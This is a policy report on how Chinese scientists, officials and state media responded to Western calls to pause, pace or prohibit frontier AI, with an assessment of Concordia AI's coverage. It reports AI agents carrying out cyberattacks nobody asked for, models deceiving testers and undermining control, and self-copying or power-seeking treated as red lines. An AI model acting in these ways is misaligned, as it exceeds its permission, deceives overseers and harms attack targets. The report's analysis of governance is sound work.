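# Chinese Reactions to Western Proposals to Pause AI or Ban Superintelligence, and Concordia AI's Record of Them

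## What did the Western proposals ask for, and how has Concordia AI recorded China's response?

Since March 2023, Western researchers, campaign groups and AI company staff have published proposals to slow, pause or prohibit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A common worry behind them is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese companies build some of the strongest models outside the United States, so a limit that left China out would not hold worldwide, and Western opponents of a slowdown often give China as their reason. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is one of the main English-language sources on what Chinese scientists, executives and officials think. It has published a newsletter on AI safety in China since 2023.

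### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The earliest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and usually called the pause letter. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, called on all AI labs to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute did not set a test for ending the pause.

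The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, clarify some of the terms. The institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Products already on the market could remain, and the pause would apply only to the few developers able to train such models. The institute suggested a threshold on the total computation used in a training run as a workable limit. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. No Chinese lab had a model at GPT-4's level in early 2023, so the pause would have mostly affected American companies.

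Two months later, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has no addressee or deadline and does not ask anyone to stop anything. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later described the statement simply as an acknowledgement of extinction risks.

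In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports developing it. More than 71,000 people have signed. The statement names no addressee, though only governments could enforce a prohibition. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how public support would be measured, or which countries' publics count. The press release for the launch, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, cites a poll covering only Americans, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence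 before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Russell, who signed, said in the same release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the motive, but the wording is still a prohibition with no end date.

In 2026 the proposals began to come from inside the AI companies, and they became milder. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, according to a count on its website. Fortune (2026) reported its publication on 28 July and listed among the signatories Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The employees wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company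 or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government only to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown or describe the circumstances that would justify one.

IFP, a Washington think tank, separates three claims in the employees' text: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. A critic in Beijing or Washington could accept the first two and reject the third.

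On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees' statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Puel (2026) pointed out the same day, in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, that Amodei had said in January that a slowdown was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

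His plan has three steps, each with its own addressee:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that the evaluators can check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since coordination between competitors can be legally difficult.
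- The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and he set no condition for ending the slower pace. He also argued for coordinated pacing on the grounds that the United States would not lose its lead, an argument that appeals more in Washington than in Beijing.

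In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay addressed to lawmakers, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not get there first. He also restated his third step, naming China. He said the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, which restrict what American technology China may buy.

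### What a signature commits someone to

These texts are often grouped together as calls to stop AI, which makes reactions to them hard to interpret. Someone who signed the Statement on AI Risk endorsed a ranking of priorities without taking a position on whether any lab should stop training models. A signatory could consistently favor more safety research at full speed.

The pause letter asked developers to take a specific action at a specific threshold for a limited time. A person could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction, because the letter also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. The superintelligence prohibition is easier to accept in one respect, since it leaves every existing system alone. It is much harder to accept in another, because it is open-ended and puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not proceed until scientists agree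 that it is safe and the public consents. A government that would tolerate a six-month delay might well refuse those terms. But the prohibition might be easy to endorse for a government that does not want to halt its own companies today.

Someone can support one of these proposals and oppose another. Amodei, for example, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wants a slower pace, yet he thinks the 2023 pause idea "made little sense" in its day and opposes a pause now. The same distinctions apply to Chinese signatures and statements. A Chinese scientist's signature on the Statement on AI Risk is not evidence of support for a ban, and rejecting Amodei's plan does not amount to denying the danger. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed the September call as "fearmongering", and in the same month President Xi Jinping said in Washington that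 AI must stay under human control.

The pause letter was addressed to all AI labs, but the 2026 proposals are addressed to American companies, the US government and its allies. They describe China as a country to coordinate with, and Amodei's also describes it as a rival to stay ahead of.

### Concordia AI and its interests

In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, Concordia AI (安远AI) said it gives expert advice on AI safety and governance, supports AI safety communities in China and promotes international cooperation. It called itself an independent institution, neither affiliated with nor funded by any government or political group. It did not name its funders in that description.

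Its leading staff have ties to the Western safety field. The founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, a former J.P. Morgan banker, is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). His colleague Kwan Yee Ng joined the writing team of the international scientific report on advanced AI safety that Bengio chairs, according to the host of a Carnegie Council podcast, *The State of AI Safety in China*. Bengio signed both of the Future of Life Institute's statements.

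Concordia AI also works with the people it reports on. In June 2023 it co-hosted a forum in Beijing where Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of AI, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao spoke alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. A year later it brought Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, to a forum in Shanghai. It also wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, according to the notes for *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Tse. Concordia AI also argues a position of its own. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse attacked the belief that China does not care about AI safety, which he sees as an excuse for American recklessness.

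The reporting can still be accurate, but an organisation that wants cooperation has a reason to notice Chinese expressions of concern sooner than Chinese indifference. The newsletter's stated subject is also China's role in *mitigating* AI risks, so a Chinese expert who thinks the risks are overblown is not an obvious subject for it. In the first issue, for example, Concordia AI reported a speech by Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, under a headline about his remark on losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI reported the remark accurately, but it was a small part of the speech, which Concordia AI's summary openly describes as largely about the benefits of large models.

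### How the newsletter works

Most items have three labelled parts. "Background" gives the event and the people, a middle part gives the content, and "Implications" gives Concordia AI's own reading. One item covers the United Nations Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023. Its content part reports that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted testing and human control so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", and that he complained about a "certain developed country" obstructing other countries' technology. Concordia AI inferred only under "Implications" that the Chinese government was aware of extreme AI risks and concerned about them. It added that it remained to be seen whether China, or any government, was willing to act.

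The separation lets a reader use the speech without accepting the inference. Concordia AI was still separating the two in 2026, in *AI Safety in China #26*. Its inferences tend to be cautious. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that a government white paper tied AI to chemical risks but not to nuclear or biological ones, and suggests that this might simply reflect a wish to advertise China's leadership of a workshop on AI and chemical safety. Any slant probably lies more in which items Concordia AI chooses than in how it interprets them.

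Translation is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Lee argues that this blurs the line between frontier risk, public safety and the security of the regime. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the *anquan* of AI in September 2026. Lee notes that Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces might spread fabricated recordings and stir up unrest. Translating *anquan* as "safety" throughout the essay would make Chen's concerns sound like Bengio's.

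Concordia AI sometimes marks the ambiguity, as in *AI Safety in China #20*, where it translated a phrase from an essay on national security as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". It did not do so in its summary of Zhang Jun's speech, where AI development must be "safe and controllable", almost the same wording as the superintelligence statement's scientific condition. The resemblance proves little, since the Chinese phrase could equally describe a chatbot that follows the censorship rules. Zhang's remark about the stop button is better evidence of concern about control, because it does not depend on the meaning of "safe".

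### Gaps in the record

Concordia AI records Chinese opinion mainly in its newsletter, its report *State of AI Safety in China*, and its website Chinese Perspectives on AI. The report has editions from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The first, from October 2023, is about 160 pages long, according to the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Ng said in *AI Policy in China* that the report covers expert and public views as well as policy, research and industry practice. The website has translations of writings on AI risk by Chinese thinkers, so readers can check a person's whole argument, which they can't do from a newsletter item of a few paragraphs.

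The newsletter started too late to follow the two 2023 statements as they came out. In the first issue, which covers roughly the three months up to mid-August 2023, Concordia AI mentioned the Statement on AI Risk only to note that the scientist Zeng Yi had signed it, and did not mention the pause letter. Concordia AI planned to publish about every two weeks, but by the end of October 2026 it had published 31 issues, or about one every five weeks. *AI Safety in China #19*, for example, came out late and covered January to March 2025.

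The gap in coverage is clearer for the superintelligence statement. The nearest issues are #24 and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, which covered China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, a revised cybersecurity law and research on AI agents that copy themselves. Neither issue discusses the statement, although Chinese scientists had signed it, so the newsletter's lack of coverage is poor evidence that there was no response in China.

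Among the issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed from May to October 2026, only Brief #29, of 23 September, mentions a Western proposal in its title or subtitle. The subtitle lists "Pacing the Frontier" between a new Chinese safety framework and the upcoming talks between China and the United States. The phrase fits both the employees' July statement and Amodei's essay, published eleven days before the brief, but the subtitle doesn't show how anyone in China received either of them.

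## Which Chinese scientists and executives signed, and why?

Few people in China signed the Western statements, but some of those few advise the government or lead well-known institutions. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), three of the more than 370 signatories of the Statement on AI Risk were Chinese when it came out in May 2023: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list published with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Zhang Jianyi, a professor in Beijing, and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics company HTC.

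Zeng had already signed the pause letter, as had Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) and some less prominent people. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted some of them, including a start-up founder and an associate dean of engineering in Hong Kong. They mostly worried about the speed of progress and about jobs. One wanted big companies to better coordinate their work on language models, and said he did not agree with everything in the letter.

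Three prominent Chinese figures signed the superintelligence statement. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* lists Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* adds Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing model developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

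Zhang Peng was the only chief executive among the signatories the Future of Life Institute counted at eight AI companies in November 2025. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The institute found no signatories from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI.

Many of the same people have also signed joint texts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings.

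| Signatory | Post | Western statements | Dialogues, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Pause letter; Statement on AI Risk | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI | Superintelligence statement | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Statement on AI Risk; superintelligence statement | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai |
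| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, BAAI | Pause letter | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu | Superintelligence statement | Beijing |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Statement on AI Risk | None |
| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Statement on AI Risk | None |

The Future of Life Institute's two lists run to tens of thousands of names, so other Chinese signatories have probably gone unnoticed.

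### Zeng Yi's argument

Zeng has explained his reasons more fully than the others. Shen (2023) interviewed him for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* in *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi") and asked why he had signed the pause letter. He answered that large generative models could turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks. Companies were all rushing to build such models, he said, and few explained how they would prevent harm. A pause would give people time to deal with some of the risks first. He doubted six months was enough, but thought it much better than no preparation.

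He did not think GPT-4 was close to outsmarting anyone. In the same interview he called current AI an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent. His immediate worries were fabricated information and the habit of handing decisions to a tool that can't bear responsibility for them. So his support for the pause did not depend on believing that superintelligence was near.

Two months later, Zeng spoke about longer-term risks at the United Nations Security Council. According to Concordia AI, he said that AI carries "a risk of causing human extinction". He argued that nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one may take decades. He asked the Council to set up a working group on near-term and long-term challenges from AI, and he wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's summary of his recommendations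 does not include a pause.

Zeng's fullest argument about superintelligence is in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts it under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Zeng distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he regards as a tool at about the human level, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and have a consciousness of its own. He argues that people would often not understand what a superintelligence thought or did, which would make it harder to control. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

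He thinks existing safety methods can handle privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation. But he expects the standard method to be ineffective for superintelligence. In that method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Ideally, in his view, a superintelligence would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own. He says one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation, and the countries with the most advanced AI bear the greatest responsibility.

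The strongest part of Zeng's argument is about goals, and it applies even to a system without consciousness, which could still pursue the wrong aim very competently. The remedy is weaker because it relies on the system becoming self-aware, and Zeng does not explain in the excerpts how anyone could tell real altruism from a good imitation.

Zeng's conclusion is also milder than the superintelligence statement's. He says it is better "to slow down a bit" to lay a foundation for safety. China Daily mentions the statement in its introduction to the interview and calls the prohibition temporary, but does not say whether Zeng signed.

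In April 2026 he came closer to the statement's scientific condition. On a panel about existential risk chaired by US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that people have neither the evidence nor a workable method to stop a superintelligence from putting humanity in catastrophic danger. The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that wants superintelligence development halted. Tsinghua University reported that all four speakers, including its policy scholar Xue Lan, considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome.

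### What Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have asked for

Yao's main public worry is deception. In June 2025 he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, according to MIRI, and called for attention to existential risks. The next month he signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement, whose signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

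Deception matters so much because developers judge a model's safety largely by testing it. If a model behaves well only during tests, it will pass them, and developers will learn little about how it will behave after release. The Shanghai signatories therefore wanted monitoring before and after release, "red lines" that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design. Yao signed the superintelligence statement three months later. His worry about deception would justify signing it, since scientists can hardly agree that a system is controllable if they can't trust the tests.

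Zhang Ya-Qin's public remarks offer less of an argument for signing. He has long been optimistic about AI. A Chinese-language text on large models from his institute at Tsinghua University put AGI ten or even twenty years away and listed models that improve their own next version as a coming trend. At the first dialogue, he said it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research.

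Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the dialogues with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the joint texts show what they want done. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives its statement in English and Chinese. The signatories recommended:

- mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives
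- independent audits of frontier developers, covering both information security and the safety of their models
- red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, including all its copies
- at least a third of companies' AI research and development budgets for safety, and at least the same proportion from government funders.

Developers of the most advanced models would also have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the red lines. The superintelligence statement also puts the burden of proof on developers, but here the regulator's approval would be enough for them to go ahead.

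IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came out of the Beijing meeting in March 2024. Its first red line, as quoted by Silicon UK, is that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The others concern seeking power, deceiving developers, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks. Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, both signed. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the statement from the Venice meeting that September. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good", as Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) reported.

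The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on more immediate risks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. They expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow. Their priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, build each country's capacity to test frontier models, restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

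One of their demands came close to a slowdown. In the full text, Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A "legal compact", rather than voluntary promises, would require testing of any model that reached a threshold and, where necessary, a delay in its release. The signatories thought delay especially important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. However, they did not ask for a delay in training, and they mentioned loss of control mainly as a future danger of which the cyber problem is a warning.

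Many more prominent Chinese figures have signed the dialogues' statements than the Western petitions, perhaps because Chinese scientists help write the statements and because the demands are specific. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer of the dialogues. Its *AI Safety in China #4* called the Oxford text a "substantive joint statement", and its chief executive, Brian Tse, later signed the Shanghai one.

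### How much weight the signatures carry

The main reason to take the signatures seriously is who signed. In 2023 Zeng was one of seven experts on the science ministry's AI governance committee, and he now heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025). Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. In tracing CnAISDA's origins, the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese participation in the Statement on AI Risk and in Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though a lower priority than economic growth.

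The scientists can also reach officials directly. After the Beijing meeting, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the safety research group FAR.AI. FAR.AI's chief executive signed the red lines himself, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit them to anything.

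A handful of signatures is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers in general think. A survey that Zeng and colleagues ran within days of the pause letter gives a rough idea. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports 566 anonymous answers to an online questionnaire. About 33% of respondents supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would have no effect. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause, but 81% wanted the mandatory framework.

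The questionnaire was online and came from a group whose head had signed the letter, so its respondents are not a representative sample. Still, the gap between a third and nine-tenths is wide, and it fits the dialogues, where Chinese scientists readily agree to rules and audits. Their signatures are not evidence of a large Chinese movement for a pause.

A signature may not predict the signatory's later views. Huang signed the pause letter, and in a mid-2025 interview he claimed, implausibly, that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. He also argued against slowing AI's capabilities, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based largely on Chinese-language sources, describes the interview.

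Zhang Peng's signature is the hardest to interpret. He has endorsed a red line against AI that improves itself without human approval and a prohibition on superintelligence, yet in 2026 Zhipu said it was aiming for a "fully self-training" model. That goal need not break the Beijing red line if people approve and assist each round of training, though "fully" suggests that they would do less and less. It also doesn't strictly contradict the superintelligence statement, because a chief executive can want a rule that binds every company and keep competing until there is one, much as Dario Amodei does at Anthropic. But Zhipu is evidently still pursuing the kind of system that the Beijing signatories wanted to restrict, so Zhang's signature is weak evidence of what the company would give up on its own.

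### Are the warnings meant for foreign ears?

Some people in Washington doubt that there is a real debate in China. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected "no parallel conversation" about the risks was going on there. A more suspicious view is that Chinese scientists voice alarm abroad to make their country look responsible or to encourage its rivals to slow down.

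Zeng's best-known statements can't refute this, because he spoke to foreign audiences at the Security Council and on the Sanders panel, and *China Daily* is an English-language newspaper. His *Wenhui Bao* interview is better evidence, since he defended the pause letter in Chinese to ordinary newspaper readers. After Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in a 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks, Tsinghua University also published a full Chinese translation within a week, in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

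Logogram offers the most direct answer to the charge that such statements are propaganda for foreigners. The essay covers Huang; Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab; and Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua. Most of its sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches that were given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted in English.

Some of the warnings also predate the Western campaigns. Huang co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI in 2021. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo told a conference in Wuzhen that people had already lost control of rudimentary machines, though they had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence.

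Some of the scientists may not mean what they say about safety, even though they say it to a Chinese audience. Logogram suggests that some experts may talk about safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted technical visionaries, and that this is more likely when their engagement with the subject is recent and limited. The money and staff they commit to safety are better evidence of sincerity than their speeches. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, whereas Huang's academy has produced little safety research. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

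Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines, but can speak quite freely where the leadership has not settled its view. Their warnings therefore show that the leadership tolerates public worry about losing control of AI, but are much weaker evidence that the leadership shares that worry. A scientist who thought China should stop training large models might also have good reason not to say so.

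## Who in China rejected a pause or slowdown, and on what grounds?

Many academics, advisers and commentators in China have argued against a slowdown since September 2026, which is probably safer there than arguing for one. Some attack the motives behind the Western proposals, saying that American companies want to protect their market or that the United States wants to hold China back. Others think the danger is too remote to justify drastic measures, or that development should come first in any case. A better-designed proposal could address the complaints about motive, but it could do little to change the belief that development comes first.

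The harshest words came from state newspapers and the people they quoted. The Foreign Ministry's answer was short and did not mention a slowdown.

### Company self-interest

Complaints about the 2023 pause letter seem mild compared with those made in 2026. In Zeng Yi's questionnaire in spring 2023, almost as many respondents said a pause would have no effect as said they opposed one. People who think a pause would be futile because nobody would comply might still welcome one that everyone kept. The South China Morning Post also reported that some practitioners criticised the letter for sowing fear.

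Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made the futility argument more fully in a blog post of 13 September 2026, though he was explaining his own career rather than answering a Western proposal. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, by the analyst Irene Zhang (2026), translates parts of the post. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip, and expects AI to match him within six months to a year. He carries on because he thinks that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models "would develop all the same".

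That is a good reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to reject a coordinated slowdown, which the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to make possible. Liu is unlikely to welcome one led by Americans, though. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to offer the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang found that comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him.

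*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the state-run tabloid Global Times on 18 September, sets out the accusation of commercial motives most fully. Its reporters pointed out that Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared the day after news that Anthropic planned a public share sale that could raise $100 billion. Anthropic was also still buying huge amounts of computing power. Liu Dian, of Fudan University's China Institute, told them that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits while newcomers struggle, so the rules would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves".

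Other academics made similar points in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report taken from the Global Times. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said portraying AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and boosts its valuation. He still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

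The danger could be real even if all of this is true. The accusation that the companies weren't slowing down themselves has also weakened since September. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote the same day that his company had slowed down "at a real competitive cost". Six weeks is not long, and Anthropic spent part of the time on security repairs that it may have needed anyway. But a company in a race loses ground by delaying, so the delay is hard to explain as marketing.

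Liu Dian's point about costs is harder to answer. Applying the rules only to frontier developers would spare small firms the costs, but not the Chinese labs just behind the leaders. The same objection also applies to some Chinese proposals, including the compulsory registration and audits that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin asked for near Oxford in 2023.

Irene Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and polls to explain American behaviour, and often miss how sincerely people like Amodei hold their beliefs. She may well be right, but Amodei's sincerity would not reassure Beijing, because he believes democracies must stay ahead of China.

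### Containment, and what Beijing answered

Amodei's September essay gives solid grounds for the charge that a slowdown is really containment. He wanted Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wanted action against chip smuggling, remote use of data centres outside China, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In a passage that People's Daily quotes, he wrote that such measures, done well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Yet he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator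 on technology policy, called this combination of restrictions and cooperation contradictory.

State newspapers went further and questioned the motives behind the proposal. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") opens by saying that the proposal only looked like a call to end cutthroat competition. A Global Times editorial said the true agenda was to curb China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial accepted that AI poses a danger, but argued that leaving China out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

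Three days later, the same newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which reported the view of Chinese experts that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. This stretches the charge of containment too far, because a charge that applies to both positions doesn't help in deciding whether to slow down.

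The Foreign Ministry was more careful. On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the call by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to slow frontier development, and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo's answer is three sentences long in the ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He called AI consequential for all humanity, said that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development", and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. He didn't name Amodei or mention the pace of development.

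Some journalists reported Guo's answer as a refusal to slow down. A Fortune article, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), reports that both presidents rejected the idea and cites Guo's answer as its evidence for Xi. Faisal writes that Guo's ministry dismissed the proposals as a scheme to preserve American supremacy, but that complaint came from the Global Times, not Guo. According to Stan, the commerce ministry replied more sharply, calling the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". But the Associated Press story on ABC News links that ministry's criticism to a separate dispute over American claims that Chinese developers had distilled US models.

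Guo's "fear-mongering" could cover warnings about AI as well as warnings about China, but he was answering a question about a package. The reporter did not ask whether Beijing would slow down if the United States did the same and lifted its chip controls. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had already said on 8 September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that quoted him, thought it unknown how either government would respond to a call for pacing. China's conduct is the best support for Bessent's view. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) reported in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. That suggests Beijing has little appetite for a slowdown, but it doesn't amount to refusing a reciprocal offer.

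Western supporters of pacing face a practical problem in seeking China's cooperation. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, asked the Associated Press, if Washington wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that one condition for cooperation is that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages.

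Lifting the chip controls might not be enough to meet Xin's condition, because Amodei wants to limit the rate of progress. Even if both countries slowed equally, his plan would favour American companies for as long as they lead. A fixed ceiling on capability, like the pause letter's GPT-4 threshold, would let the country behind catch up.

### Is the danger remote?

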